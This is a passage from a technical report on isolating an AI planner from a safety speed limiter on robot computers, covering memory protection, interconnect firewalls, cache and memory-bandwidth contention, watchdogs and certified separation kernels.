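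An SMMU protects the limiter only from devices whose requests pass through it, and only if their identity numbers are right. The undated web guide *Security and Safety by Isolation* warns that a DMA channel with the wrong identity gets that identity's access rights, and its requests then pass every later check. The guide also warns that trusted software must set up the tables and lock them before Linux starts, because otherwise the separation depends on Linux respecting it. On the robot, the AI partition's address map must also exclude the SMMU's own registers. Linux has SMMU drivers, and one with access to the registers could replace the hypervisor's settings during normal startup.

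### Firewalls between processors

A hypervisor controls only the cores it runs on, and many chips for robots and vehicles have other cores as well. *Pattern-Based Logical Isolation for Safety-Critical Multicore Systems* (Dörr, 2024) uses one such chip, AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, for case studies. The chip has four fast cores that suit Linux and two slower real-time cores that would suit a speed limiter. The real-time cores have a memory protection unit, but it restricts only the programs on those cores, so it can't stop a fast core or a DMA engine from overwriting the limiter.

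For this reason, chip makers put firewalls on the interconnect, the network that links cores, devices and memory. The Zynq has eight for memory and one for peripherals. Every request carries a 10-bit number that identifies its source. The firewall checks the source, the address and the type of access against its rules. It either marks a forbidden request so that the receiver rejects it, or diverts the request to a dummy receiver. NXP's i.MX 8M sorts the sources into four domains and gives each domain its own permissions. If the builders leave the firewalls open, a DMA engine with no SMMU in front of it can write anywhere.

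The source numbers aren't always unique. Dörr notes that on the Zynq, some of the traffic that keeps caches consistent has the same number as one of the real-time cores, so a rule that admits the limiter's core would also admit this traffic. Correct firewall settings are also hard to find because they require detailed knowledge of the chip and all its software. Dörr therefore wrote a tool that generates the settings from a model of the system and lists the cascading failures that remain possible. Chip makers' tools typically generate settings for one chip and leave the analysis to the engineers.

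Some firewalls report an error to the processor when they refuse a request, while others return zero for a forbidden read and silently drop a forbidden write. Silent refusal suits security because an intruder learns nothing from it, but it is a poor choice for a limiter. If an incorrect firewall rule blocked the limiter from reading a wheel-speed sensor, the limiter would read a speed of zero and treat a moving robot as stationary.

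Texas Instruments' *Implementing Mixed Criticality* (2022) describes chips whose safety cores form an "island" with its own voltage, clock and reset. The island can keep working while the rest of the chip crashes or restarts. A limiter on such an island needs no hypervisor of its own, but it still depends on the firewalls.

### Interrupts, clocks and resets

When the LiDAR has a new measurement, it sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a core stop its current work and run the LiDAR's driver. On Arm chips, all partitions share the distributor, the part of the interrupt controller that sets each interrupt's priority and which core receives it. If Linux could write to the distributor freely, a bug in Linux could turn off the LiDAR's interrupt or route it to a core that doesn't handle it. The limiter would then be using old distances even though its memory was intact.

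*Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) describes the usual solution, which is to leave the interrupt distributor out of every partition's table so that each attempt to use it causes a fault. The hypervisor then checks the request and carries it out only if the interrupt belongs to that partition. It must do this even on systems that deliver interrupts directly to partitions.

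On many chips, interrupts also go through the hypervisor. Ramsauer and colleagues measured the added delay on an NVIDIA Jetson TK1 board with Jailhouse. The average response time rose from 0.45 to about 1.26 microseconds, and the worst under load was 5.56 microseconds. These delays are negligible for a control cycle of 100 milliseconds.

Access to clock registers can cause interference even when all the software works correctly. At the end of start-up, Linux normally saves power by switching off clocks that none of its drivers has claimed. The LiDAR port belongs to the safety partition, so Linux has no driver for it and will turn it off if it can reach the port's clock register. Access to reset registers can cause greater disruption, because one write can restart a device, a core or the whole chip.

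The hypervisor can intercept requests to power, clock and reset controls, and refuse any that would affect another partition. This is harder where one clock supplies devices in both partitions, because the hypervisor must account for that dependency. Separate clocks and resets, like those of the Texas Instruments island, remove the problem.

### Firmware inside the devices

Many devices contain small processors that run firmware, the software that the manufacturer supplies with the device. Fiedler, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying the de facto OS of a production SoC*, argue that a machine's real operating system includes this firmware, along with security processors and DMA engines, because they drive the hardware.

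If a bug in the firmware of a network controller or GPU produces a wrong address, the SMMU can block the write, just as it would for a faulty driver. Firmware on the processors that start the chip or manage its power is more dangerous, because on some chips these processors can access all memory and the clock registers. If their requests bypass the SMMU and the firewalls, a firmware bug can overwrite the limiter or the hypervisor. A robot builder can rarely inspect this firmware and has to rely on the chip maker's documentation to find out what it can access.

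### Dedicated devices or virtual ones

Static partitioning is the simplest way to divide devices. Martins and Pinto describe it as having three properties. Each virtual core has its own physical core, so the hypervisor needs no scheduler. Memory allocation is fixed at build time or start-up. Each device, together with its interrupts, belongs to one partition.

Jailhouse takes this approach, and Ramsauer and colleagues demonstrated it on a drone. The flight-control software ran on two of a chip's four cores and had exclusive access to the sensor ports, while Linux used the other two cores for tasks such as Wi-Fi and camera tracking. Jailhouse needed about 7,400 lines of code for that type of processor. By the same count, Quest-V, a research system that also divides hardware statically, had 140,000 lines, half of them device drivers. A hypervisor that doesn't operate devices can be much smaller,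 which leaves fewer places where a fault could affect every partition.

Static partitioning needs extra hardware because a partition can't use another partition's idle cores or network port. *Static Hardware Partitioning on RISC-V* (2022) points out that the method assumes the machine has more computing resources than its work requires.

If a second device is too expensive, partitions can share one through a virtual driver. One partition, or the hypervisor, operates the real device. The other partitions have a driver that places requests in shared memory and waits for responses. A partition that uses a virtual device depends on the software that operates the real one, even if the sharing itself can be safe. For instance, the hypervisor Xen usually relies on a privileged virtual machine, typically running Linux, to manage devices for the others. If the limiter received its LiDAR data that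 way, a crash in that Linux would cut off the data. A newer form of Xen starts all virtual machines directly and can give each its own devices.

A shared bus outside the chip can defeat the partitioning inside it. Rushby cites the loss of the spacecraft Clementine, where a software fault sent garbage over an unsupervised bus and a device decoded it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. If the robot's motor controller shared a cable with a gripper that the planner operates, the planner could send commands to the motors without accessing the limiter's memory or registers. The motor controller needs its own cable, or something on the shared cable that blocks the planner's motor commands.

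Storage is the hardest device to share. The partition that manages the disk or flash chip must give each client a separate file system, and Rushby considered this about as hard to assure as protecting main memory, because a flaw could let one client overwrite another's files. The robot's flash chip holds the limiter's program and the sizes of its protective zones. If Linux manages the chip, a bug could alter these files while the limiter runs normally from memory, and the damage would take effect at the next start. Address tables don't prevent this, so the safety partition should have its own flash chip, or trusted code should verify a checksum or signature before the limiter starts.

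Jailhouse has a related weakness. Linux starts first, installs the hypervisor underneath itself and then loads the programs for the other partitions. Until the hypervisor takes over, Linux has access to everything, including the limiter's program. Even afterwards, Linux can use a command to shut down other partitions, so a builder who runs the planner in that Linux has to make sure the planner can't switch off the limiter.

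### When both partitions use the GPU

The example limiter needs no GPU because it only compares LiDAR distances with thresholds. But a builder might want the safety partition to detect people in camera images, using a small neural network that runs on the same GPU as the planner.

A GPU has its own MMU, and its driver writes the address tables that keep different programs' data apart. As long as the GPU belongs only to the AI partition, bugs in this driver should have little effect on the limiter, because the GPU's memory accesses still go through the SMMU, which confines them to Linux's memory.

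When two partitions share one GPU, the SMMU has to apply a different table for each partition's work. It can do this only if the GPU marks each request with a number that identifies the partition. Some GPUs support virtualization in this way and give each partition what looks like its own GPU. The limiter then depends on the GPU's hardware and firmware, but not on the Linux driver, to attach the right number to every request.

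If the GPU has only one ID number, the SMMU has to let it reach the memory that both partitions use for GPU work. Only the GPU's own page tables then separate the planner's data from the safety partition's, and any software that can write those tables can reach both sets of data. The hypervisor or a trusted partition therefore has to own the GPU and check every entry that Linux requests. GPU drivers are large and complicated, so this adds a lot of code that must work correctly.

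*Security and Safety by Isolation* describes two further protections in AMD's GPUs. One reserves a region of memory for the GPU's security processor. The other encrypts marked pages, so a device that reads them gets only scrambled data. Encryption keeps data secret, but it doesn't help the person detector much, because a stray write would still destroy its data.

Separate memory also doesn't prevent the planner from hanging the GPU. The usual fix is to reset the GPU, which discards both partitions' work. The two partitions would also compete for GPU time and the memory bus, which is a temporal isolation problem. A limiter that can work without the GPU avoids these problems.

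### One page in two partitions

The address tables protect the limiter only if they contain the right addresses. Suppose an engineer wants to give Linux another 64 MB and moves the start of its region from 128 MB down to 64 MB, forgetting that the limiter's region extends to 80 MB. The last 16 MB of the limiter's memory now also belong to Linux. The MMU raises no fault, because both partitions have valid entries for these pages. If the limiter doesn't yet use that memory, every test will pass, and the robot may work for months until an update makes the limiter grow into it.

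Partitions need some shared pages to exchange data, so a hypervisor can't reject every overlap. Jailhouse lets two partitions share any page, even a page of device registers, and leaves the software in the partitions to coordinate access.

The builders can state the rule exactly, though. Let *W* be all physical addresses that the AI partition's cores or devices can write, and let *U* be all those that the safety partition's cores or devices read or write. *W* ∩ *U* must contain only the 1 MB for the planner's proposals, and *W* must contain none of the hypervisor's memory. A simple program can check this from the tables that the hypervisor actually loads, including the SMMU's tables, and the firewall rules. If it leaves out the SMMU's tables or the firewall rules, it might approve a map in which Linux can't write to the limiter's memory but the camera can.

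This check also covers the clock and interrupt registers if the list of addresses includes them. It doesn't cover the files on the flash chip or the cable to the motors, because neither has an entry in an address table.

### A flipped bit in the translation hardware

Rushby pointed out that even when the tables are correct, radiation can flip a single bit in a chip and make one partition write into another's memory. Rushby left hardware faults in general outside the purpose of partitioning, but this kind of fault is different because it could not have happened on separate processors.

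The size of this added risk depends on where the bit is. Rushby first considered partitions without an MMU, in which extra instructions inside each program check its addresses. Suppose the limiter shares a processor with *n* other programs of similar size. A flip hits any one of the programs with probability *p*, and a program that is hit damages one of the others with probability *x*. The *n* neighbours together have *n* times the chance of being hit, but the damage falls on the limiter only one time in *n*. The limiter's total risk is therefore

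*p* + *n* × *p* × *x* × (1/*n*) = *p* × (1 + *x*).

Since *x* is at most 1, sharing the processor can at worst double the limiter's risk, and the number of neighbours makes no difference. Rushby expected the increase to be small.

A bit flip inside the MMU can do more damage. On the robot, the hypervisor's table maps Linux's address 40 MB to 168 MB. Since 168 is 128 + 32 + 8, if the bit worth 128 flips to 0 in the MMU's stored copy of this entry, the result is 40 MB, which is the limiter's memory. Every write that Linux and the planner make to that page then goes to the limiter's memory until the MMU discards the entry, even though both are working correctly.

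Rushby proposed either a fault-tolerant MMU or one that checks addresses without translating them. With a checking MMU, a flipped bit might permit a forbidden address, but correct software would never use it, so it would take two faults to cause harm. Hard-wired limits would be better still. Robot builders buy ready-made chips and can't choose among these designs, but the interconnect's firewalls similarly check addresses without changing them. If the limiter runs on a separate real-time core, a firewall would block the stray write because the request still carries a Linux core's number. The firewall can't distinguish the two partitions if their cores share a number.

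*Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) lists parity bits and error-correcting codes among the usual protections for memory separation. These detect or repair single flipped bits. A builder needs to find out whether they cover the MMU's stored entries as well as main memory. Rushby showed that the route exists but gave no figure for how often such flips occur, so his argument cannot be used to estimate how much the route adds to the limiter's failure rate.

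### Tests that inject faults

Cesarano and colleagues also criticise the state of testing. Safety standards require isolation in general terms but give evaluators little guidance on what to test in a hypervisor or how to test it. Fault injection, which deliberately corrupts a running system, and fuzzing, which sends it many unexpected inputs, each cover only some of the isolation mechanisms.

In *Certify the Uncertified*, Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022) injected faults into the Jailhouse hypervisor on a Banana Pi, a small two-core board. One core ran Linux, and the other ran FreeRTOS, a real-time operating system, with about 20 simple tasks. The team added a few lines of code to Jailhouse that flipped random bits in the processor's registers while the hypervisor was handling a fault or a request from a partition. Medium-intensity tests corrupted one register every 100 calls, and high-intensity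 tests corrupted several every 50 calls. Each test lasted one minute.

In the medium-intensity tests, the team targeted the hypervisor's fault handling on the FreeRTOS core. FreeRTOS kept working in most of them. In a small number, its core stopped but Linux was unaffected, so the hypervisor contained the failure. In 30% of the tests, however, the whole system crashed.

The 30% figure covers a whole minute of injected errors, which were far more frequent than radiation would cause, so it isn't the chance that one flipped bit will crash the machine. The errors were in the hypervisor's own work, so the tests show that the hypervisor is a single point of failure where one error can stop both partitions, but not that a fault in Linux can reach FreeRTOS. On the robot, the planner and the limiter would stop together, and the motors might continue at their last speed unless the motor controller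 stops them when commands stop arriving.

In the high-intensity tests, when the errors hit the core that ran Linux, Jailhouse correctly rejected the request to create the FreeRTOS partition. When they hit the other core, Jailhouse created the partition and listed it as running, but FreeRTOS produced no output. Only destroying and recreating the partition fixed it. A robot that relied on the hypervisor's status report would start moving without a working limiter. A separate timer that cuts motor power when the limiter misses a cycle would catch this failure.

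## Temporal isolation: processor time, caches, memory bandwidth and accelerators

The second premise of the claim about the example robot is that the AI partition cannot make the speed limiter late. A hypervisor can reserve a core, or a fixed share of one, for the limiter, and the planner cannot take it. But the limiter and the planner also use the same caches and memory controller at the same time, and most chips offer only partial control over this sharing. In experiments, software running on other cores has slowed programs by anything from a few per cent to a factor of more than 300.

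### Fixed time slots on one core

Partitions on a single core take turns. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, describes how operating systems that follow ARINC 653 schedule them. The operating system repeats a fixed schedule, for example every 50 milliseconds, in which each partition has a slot at a set time. Before a slot begins, the operating system sets a hardware timer. When the timer fires, it interrupts whatever is running, and the operating system switches to the next partition. The planner doesn't have to cooperate, so an endless loop in its code takes no processor time from the limiter.

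Suppose the limiter needs 4 ms of processor time in every 10 ms. The builders might give it a 5 ms slot and leave the other 5 ms to the AI partition. The spare millisecond usually goes unused, and a LiDAR measurement that arrives just after the limiter has read its input waits almost 10 ms for the next slot.

Some interference remains even on one core. At the start of the limiter's slot, the caches are full of the planner's data, so the limiter's first memory accesses are slow. According to *Robust partitioning is dead*, an article by the hypervisor maker Lynx, this delay is short and predictable enough for a modest margin to cover it. A DMA transfer can cause more trouble. If the planner starts a long one near the end of its slot, it continues into the limiter's slot and competes with the limiter for memory, so the operating system has to cut off such transfers in time. The ARINC 653 standard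 itself states that compliance does not assure robust partitioning. Still, Rapita Systems considers the single-core problem largely solved.

### What separate cores still share

Robot chips have several cores, so builders usually give the limiter one of its own. The limiter can then run whenever it needs to, and no reserved time slot goes unused. However, the cores still share much of the path to memory. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) describes this path for NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer. Each of its 12 cores has two private caches, of 64 KB and 256 KB. Each group of four cores shares a 2 MB cache, and all 12 share a further 4 MB cache, followed by the interconnect, the memory controller and the main memory.

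Main memory consists of banks, and each bank is a grid of rows. To read a value, a bank copies the whole row into a buffer. Another read from the same row is quick, but a read from a different row must wait while the bank closes the first row and opens the second. Different banks can work in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to queue. The limiter's requests can therefore wait behind the planner's even though the two never touch the same data.

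If contention triples the limiter's run time from 4 ms to 12 ms, it exceeds its 10 ms period and misses every deadline, even though it has its own core and the hypervisor is working correctly. The limiter can tolerate an increase in run time of at most a factor of 2.5.

Contention lengthens only the time a program spends waiting for shared hardware. If the limiter spends 2 of its 4 ms computing and 2 ms waiting for memory, memory accesses must take five times as long to triple the total to 12 ms (2 + 5 × 2). A program that stays inside its core's private caches is very hard to slow down. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests on a Rockchip RK3588, a program that computes a robot's position rarely used the shared cache and barely slowed, while one that computes depth from pairs of images slowed noticeably. The example limiter is small enough to fit in private caches, but every new LiDAR scan arrives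 through main memory, so it can't avoid contention completely. A monitor that processes images is much more exposed to contention.

### Neural networks as neighbours

*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured this contention on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose 20 processor cores share 128 GB of memory with the GPU. The cores ran typical robot tasks, such as mapping obstacles from LiDAR scans and estimating distances from two cameras. These tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model was generating text on the GPU. They didn't slow down on a server with an H200, a GPU that has its own memory. A slowdown by a factor of 2.5 would use up the invented limiter's entire 10 ms.

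The traffic comes from the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, reads 15.2 GB from memory, whereas the robot tasks moved at most 1.6 GB per run. Caches of a few megabytes can't hold the weights, so the GPU reads all of them again for each token. This takes at least 56 ms at the DGX Spark's rated 273 GB per second, so the memory is almost constantly busy while the model runs. The GPU also keeps thousands of requests waiting at once, while a core has only a few, and the side with more requests waiting seems to get preference.

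None of this is a fault, so it falls into the gap that Haworth pointed out in the wording of ISO 26262. Zhang and Ma tested only the DGX Spark, but there is little reason to expect NVIDIA's robot modules to do much better. The Jetson Thor has the same memory bandwidth as the Spark, and the Jetson Orin has less.

The planner can also slow down. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) reports that memory contention alone can slow diffusion policies, a type of network that generates robot movements, from about 30 frames per second to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor load.

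### Deliberately hostile neighbours

The claim that the limiter works whatever happens in the AI partition has to hold even for software written to slow the limiter down. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) made a program on its own core run more than 300 times slower on a popular embedded board. Dividing the shared cache between the programs didn't help, because the attack filled a small internal queue for data leaving the cache.

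More recent attacks target the memory banks. In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) ran a victim program that reads a large array on one core of a Raspberry Pi 5, and hostile programs on the other three. When the hostile programs wrote only to addresses in a single bank, the victim ran 88 times slower, even though the hostile programs together used less than 440 MB per second, under 3% of what the memory can deliver. Hostile programs that read from all the banks used the most bandwidth but slowed the victim least.

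For example, suppose the victim sends one request to each of eight banks, and a neighbour also sends eight requests. If the neighbour spreads its requests evenly across the banks, each of the victim's requests waits behind at most one of them. If the neighbour sends all eight to one bank, the victim's request to that bank may wait behind all of them, and the victim cannot continue until that request is done.

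An attacker has to know which addresses belong to which bank. The team worked this out for each of its four boards, including a Jetson AGX Orin with 256 banks, and published its tool. A faulty planner is unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. The factor of 88 also comes from a victim that reads mostly from main memory, so a small limiter should be affected much less. Still, the experiment shows that total traffic is a poor measure of danger.

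### Dividing the cache

A cache is divided into sets, and each set has several slots, called ways, that each hold one line of data (64 bytes on these chips). A line's address determines its set, but the line can go into any way of that set. Builders can therefore divide a cache by sets or by ways.

Cache colouring divides the cache's sets between partitions. Some of the address bits that select a set also identify the 4 KB page, so the hypervisor can control which sets a partition uses by choosing its pages. On AMD's ZCU102 board, this gives 16 groups of pages, called colours. If Linux gets 12 colours and the limiter gets four, Linux can't push the limiter's data out of the shared cache. But Linux can then use only three quarters of main memory, and the hypervisor has to map memory in small pages, which slows address translation. Some caches scramble the address before they select a set,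 which can make colouring fail without warning. Pradhan and colleagues checked two Rockchip chips for this before they relied on colouring.

Way partitioning needs hardware support. Arm's DynamIQ Shared Unit, which contains the shared cache in many recent Arm chips, divides 16 ways into four groups and lets each core store new data only in the groups assigned to it. Assigning the groups takes only a few register writes, but Linux must not be able to change those registers. The scheme allows at most four separate shares, and programs that access memory at evenly spaced addresses can slow down because they have fewer ways available in each set.

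In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, both methods reduced slowdowns and neither was better overall. Programs still competed for main memory, and a neighbouring program with a smaller share of the cache started using main memory sooner. Giving a program too small a share can even make its slowdown worse. On the RK3568, a neighbour that wrote constantly to memory slowed an object-tracking program by a factor of 1.59 without partitioning, and by a factor of 2.8 when the tracking program got only a quarter of the cache.

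Dividing the cache's space also leaves its bandwidth shared. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an attack that floods one bank of the shared cache and slows a victim by up to ten times, even though the victim has its own core and its own share of the cache, assigned by cache colouring.

### Budgets for memory traffic

A budget limits how often a core can access main memory. MemGuard (2013), the best-known system that enforces such budgets, uses the counters that most processors have for events such as cache misses. It gives each core a number of memory accesses per period, stalls the core when its counter reaches that number, and lets it continue when the next period begins.

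Suppose the hypervisor allows a Linux core, each millisecond, 16,000 cache lines of 64 bytes, or about 1.02 GB per second. This seems very strict on a Jetson AGX Orin, whose memory can deliver 204.8 GB per second.

The budget would not stop a hostile core, however. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that a bank on that board needs about 60 nanoseconds between requests for different rows. A core that sends all 16,000 requests to one bank keeps it busy for 16,000 × 60 ns = 0.96 ms, or 96% of every millisecond. In this worst case, a single bank can deliver only about 1 GB per second, a figure that has hardly changed over several generations of memory. The budget also does not limit when in the period the traffic occurs. A core that can read 10 GB per second could use its whole budget in the first tenth of each millisecond.

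On a simulated four-core chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit three hostile cores to 53 MB per second, about a twentieth of the hypothetical budget, to keep the victim's slowdown near 10%. A planner could hardly work under this limit, since reading one uncompressed full-HD colour image would take almost 120 ms.

To address this, the team counts the accesses to each bank separately, so ordinary programs, which spread their requests over many banks, can use several times the single budget in total. With eight banks, vision and matrix programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single budget, and the victim was almost as well protected. The circuit added less than 0.5% to the chip's area and reduced its maximum clock speed by 3%. But it exists only as an open-source design, and robot builders can't add it to a chip they have bought.

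Ordinary budgets still help against neighbours that are merely busy. *ROSGuard* (2025) applies them to programs built on ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, on a Jetson AGX Orin. For the example robot, the hypervisor should enforce the budget, as in *H-MBR* (2025), because a faulty Linux could switch off a budget it enforced itself. Budgets based on the cores' counters also don't count GPU traffic, which may be most of the total.

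### Controls built into the chip

Arm's Memory Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM) could cover more of the path between the processor and memory. Each memory request carries a partition number, and caches, interconnects and memory controllers that support MPAM use this number to limit how much cache space or bandwidth each partition gets. However, most MPAM features are optional, and manufacturers can decide how some of them behave.

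Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Work-in-Progress*, carried out the first practical test, on a 12-core Radxa Orion O6 board. Seven busy cores made an image-processing program run eight times slower. Giving this program 10 of the shared cache's 12 ways reduced the slowdown to a factor of three. The memory bandwidth control was less convincing. Its settings run from 0 to 63, and a higher number is supposed to give a core lower priority. Switching it on helped substantially, but raising the busy cores' setting from 0 to 63 made almost no further difference. Raising the setting of the image-processing program's own core instead led to slowdowns that reached a factor of 100 in some tests. In another test, a core's bandwidth nearly doubled when its priority fell. The team couldn't explain these results, partly because the chip has no public reference manual.

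A safety argument can't rely on a control that behaves like this. Support is improving. Linux kernel developers merged an MPAM driver in December 2025, according to the change log, but Zhang and Ma report that the DGX Spark's firmware doesn't enable MPAM.

In *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications*, Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) describe a research chip designed from the start for predictable timing. An unrestricted DMA transfer made a critical task's memory accesses 225 times slower. The chip's traffic shapers, which split long transfers into short pieces and give each source a budget, reduced access times by a factor of 44.4, to about five times what they were without the transfer. When the team also gave the task more than half of the shared cache, it reached 75% of its undisturbed performance.

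In a second experiment, two accelerators shared on-chip memory, and one made the other 12.2 times slower. When each had a private path to its own memory banks, both ran at full speed. Complete separation thus worked better than rationing. The chip uses only 1.2 watts and has 1 MB of shared on-chip memory, so it couldn't run a large planner. But if a bigger chip has a small core with private memory, builders can apply the same idea by running the limiter on that core.

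### Scheduling the accelerator

If the hardware can't limit the GPU, software can give it less work at critical moments. One method is to pause the neural network whenever an urgent task runs, but the pause can come too late. When Zhang and Ma tried this with the pause command of SGLang, a program that runs language models, the worst-affected robot task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines. The command takes effect only after the model finishes its current pass through the network, which takes about 70 ms for one token, and the tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms. Limiting the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units didn't help much either.

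Their scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass into layers, because the amount of data each layer reads is known in advance. It estimates from past runs how much each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays a task, and admits only as many layers as the task can tolerate. Suppose the invented limiter takes 4 ms when it runs alone, must finish within 10 ms, and is delayed by 4 ms for each gigabyte the GPU reads. The GPU can then read (10 − 4) / 4 = 1.5 GB per cycle, so a 15.2 GB pass must be spread over at least 11 cycles.

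With Ripple, every robot task missed less than 2% of its deadlines, and the language model kept 90.4% of the speed it had with SGLang's pause command. A 2% limit may suit a task that updates a map, but a limiter that runs 100 times a second could miss two cycles every second. More seriously, Ripple runs on the same Linux system as the neural network, and most of its code modifies SGLang. On the example robot, it would be part of the AI partition, so the limiter would depend on the planner's software restraining itself. Ripple is a good way to make normal operation smoother, but the second premise requires a mechanism that the AI partition can't switch off.

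A limiter that itself uses the GPU is subject to further delays. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that, on Jetson boards, the time needed to start work on the GPU grows with the number of programs that share it.

### Is robust partitioning attainable?

In aviation, a company may test each application on a multicore chip separately if the chip provides "robust partitioning". For this, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), the American counterpart of AMC 20-193, requires that partitions not corrupt each other's storage or use more than their share of any shared resource. Partitions must also stay within their allotted execution time on their cores, whether the other cores are all idle or all busy.

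According to Lynx, Francisco Cazorla and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center consider this practically impossible on today's multicore chips. They distinguish resources that software can allocate explicitly, such as regions of memory, from those that the hardware allocates at the moment of use. Most are of the second kind, including memory row buffers and interconnect ports. Chip makers deliberately provide fewer of these than the cores could use at once, to get better average performance for the money. One uncontrolled resource is enough to break the partitioning, and chips have many, some of which the public manuals may not mention.

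Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview* takes the opposite view. Its operating system limits each core's traffic on the interconnect, which the company says controls access to everything reached through it. In its example, this reduces the worst-case run time from 13 times the single-core figure to less than twice that figure. The invented limiter would then finish in less than 8 ms and meet its deadline. But the company doesn't name the chip or the neighbouring workload, and the attacks on single banks show how strongly the slowdown depends on the workload.

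Both sides sell products, and Lynx recommends its own hypervisor for the harder route. In *Consolidation Without Compromise*, Lynx tells buyers to look for systems where "nothing" changes for the critical partition when the least critical one fails. Lynx also admits there that sharing a GPU makes the timing of other GPU tasks "a question instead of a guarantee".

Part of the dispute is over what "robust partitioning" means. If it means that neighbours have no effect at all, no ordinary multicore chip has it. Rapita Systems reads the regulators' definition as requiring only that each partition meets its deadlines despite the interference. Under this reading, a limiter that takes 4 ms alone and never more than 8 ms alongside other software is robustly partitioned if its allotment is 8 ms. It is hard to show that the limiter will never exceed 8 ms, whatever software runs beside it. A test can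 cover the company's current planner, but the arrangement was attractive because the company could replace the planner without repeating the safety argument.

The regulators don't say whether robust partitioning is possible. A company that cannot demonstrate it can still test an application separately if it shows that it has prevented or controlled the interference affecting that application. Only software without such protection has to be tested with the other applications running. If a robot builder retrains a network without changing its size, the network's memory traffic should stay much the same, but a larger network or a second camera would require new timing tests. The FAA also suggests a "safety net" outside the multicore chip, most simply a watchdog, to contain failures whatever their source.

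### Late limiters and watchdogs

The example robot's watchdog is a separate timer that cuts motor power when the limiter is late. It should be outside the main chip, and only the safety partition should be able to reset it. With a timeout of 20 ms, a robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 6 cm before the watchdog acts, and then needs its braking distance to stop. With this watchdog, a late limiter is mostly a nuisance for a wheeled robot on a level warehouse floor.

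The watchdog can, however, miss a limiter that keeps running but uses old data. Suppose contention has tripled the limiter's run time to 12 ms, and the limiter processes LiDAR scans in the order they arrive, one every 10 ms. It resets the watchdog every 12 ms, so the timer never runs out. But it falls 2 ms further behind with each scan, and after 50 scans it is using distances that are 100 ms too old. The robot moves 30 cm in that 100 ms. The limiter should therefore always take the newest scan, check its age, and reset the watchdog only after a complete check on fresh data.

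Stops also interrupt the robot's work. If the limiter overran the timeout in only 1 of every 100,000 cycles, a robot with a 10 ms cycle would stop about every 17 minutes. A longer timeout might not help much, because contention from a neural network can last for a whole 70 ms pass, or seven consecutive cycles.

Stopping is dangerous for some machines. A drone without motor power falls, a walking robot may topple onto someone, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Aircraft functions must keep working through faults, so, as Rushby notes, airliners typically had at least four copies of the primary flight-control computer and three of the autopilot.

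Such machines need a backup that takes over when the limiter is late, such as a small separate controller that lands the drone or steers the car to the roadside. That controller must always be on time, but it can be simple enough to run from its own memory, which the planner cannot access. Without a backup, the limiter's deadline becomes a safety requirement, and the builders have to show that no workload in the AI partition can make the limiter late.

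## Hypervisors, separation kernels and Linux partitions: what is trusted and what is certified

Address tables and time slots protect the speed limiter only if the software that sets them up works correctly. This software and the hardware beneath it form the trusted computing base, everything that must work for the isolation to hold. The example robot's builders can separate the planner from the limiter with a separation kernel, a hypervisor or Linux, and their choice determines how much code the limiter depends on. Suppliers sell certified products of all three kinds, but each certificate has conditions that the builders must meet before it applies to their robot.

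### Privilege levels

Arm processors have up to four levels of privilege. Ordinary programs run at the lowest level, operating systems at the second and hypervisors at the third. Software at the fourth switches the chip between two modes, called the secure world and the normal world. *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, an analysis from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical machines, describes what software at each level can do. An operating system can change the registers and address tables of all its programs, and a hypervisor can do the same to all its operating systems. A fault in any software with more privilege than the safety monitor can therefore disable the monitor.

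If the planner and the limiter run under one Linux kernel, the limiter depends on that whole kernel, including drivers that only the planner uses. With a hypervisor or a separation kernel, the limiter depends on that layer and on the operating system in its own partition. The safety partition's operating system is a separate choice, and Nesti and colleagues' rover used Linux there.

### PikeOS

PikeOS, made by SYSGO, closely follows Rushby's idea of a separation kernel. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2022), describes how PikeOS is constructed in a certification report. A microkernel runs with full privileges and divides memory and processor time among the partitions. A second component, the system software, sets up the partitions and the communication between them. It runs in the processor's restricted mode but has every permission PikeOS can grant, so the limiter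 depends on it too. The system's builders define the partitions, their devices and their message channels in a table at build time.

The 2022 certificate covers the microkernel and the system software on three processor families. It excludes the platform support package, which adapts PikeOS to a particular board, and any driver that runs inside the kernel. This code has the kernel's privileges and could overwrite the limiter's memory, so the builders have to justify it separately. SYSGO's *Common Criteria* describes the same limit on the company's certification kit.

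The exclusion affects how the robot can run Linux. According to SYSGO's *PikeOS*, builders can either use a Linux that SYSGO has adapted to request services from PikeOS or run Linux with the processor's virtualization features. For the second method, PikeOS uses a hypervisor driver inside its kernel, and the 2022 certificate doesn't cover that driver.

A later certificate, which BSI (2023) issued for two NXP chips, covers this driver, the platform support package and a clock driver. It also covers a network driver that runs in an ordinary partition, where a fault should do less damage. The larger chip has four small Cortex-A53 cores and is far less powerful than the chips that run robot planners, so the builders of the example robot would have to extend the evidence to their own board.

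### QNX, ACRN and VOSYSmonitor

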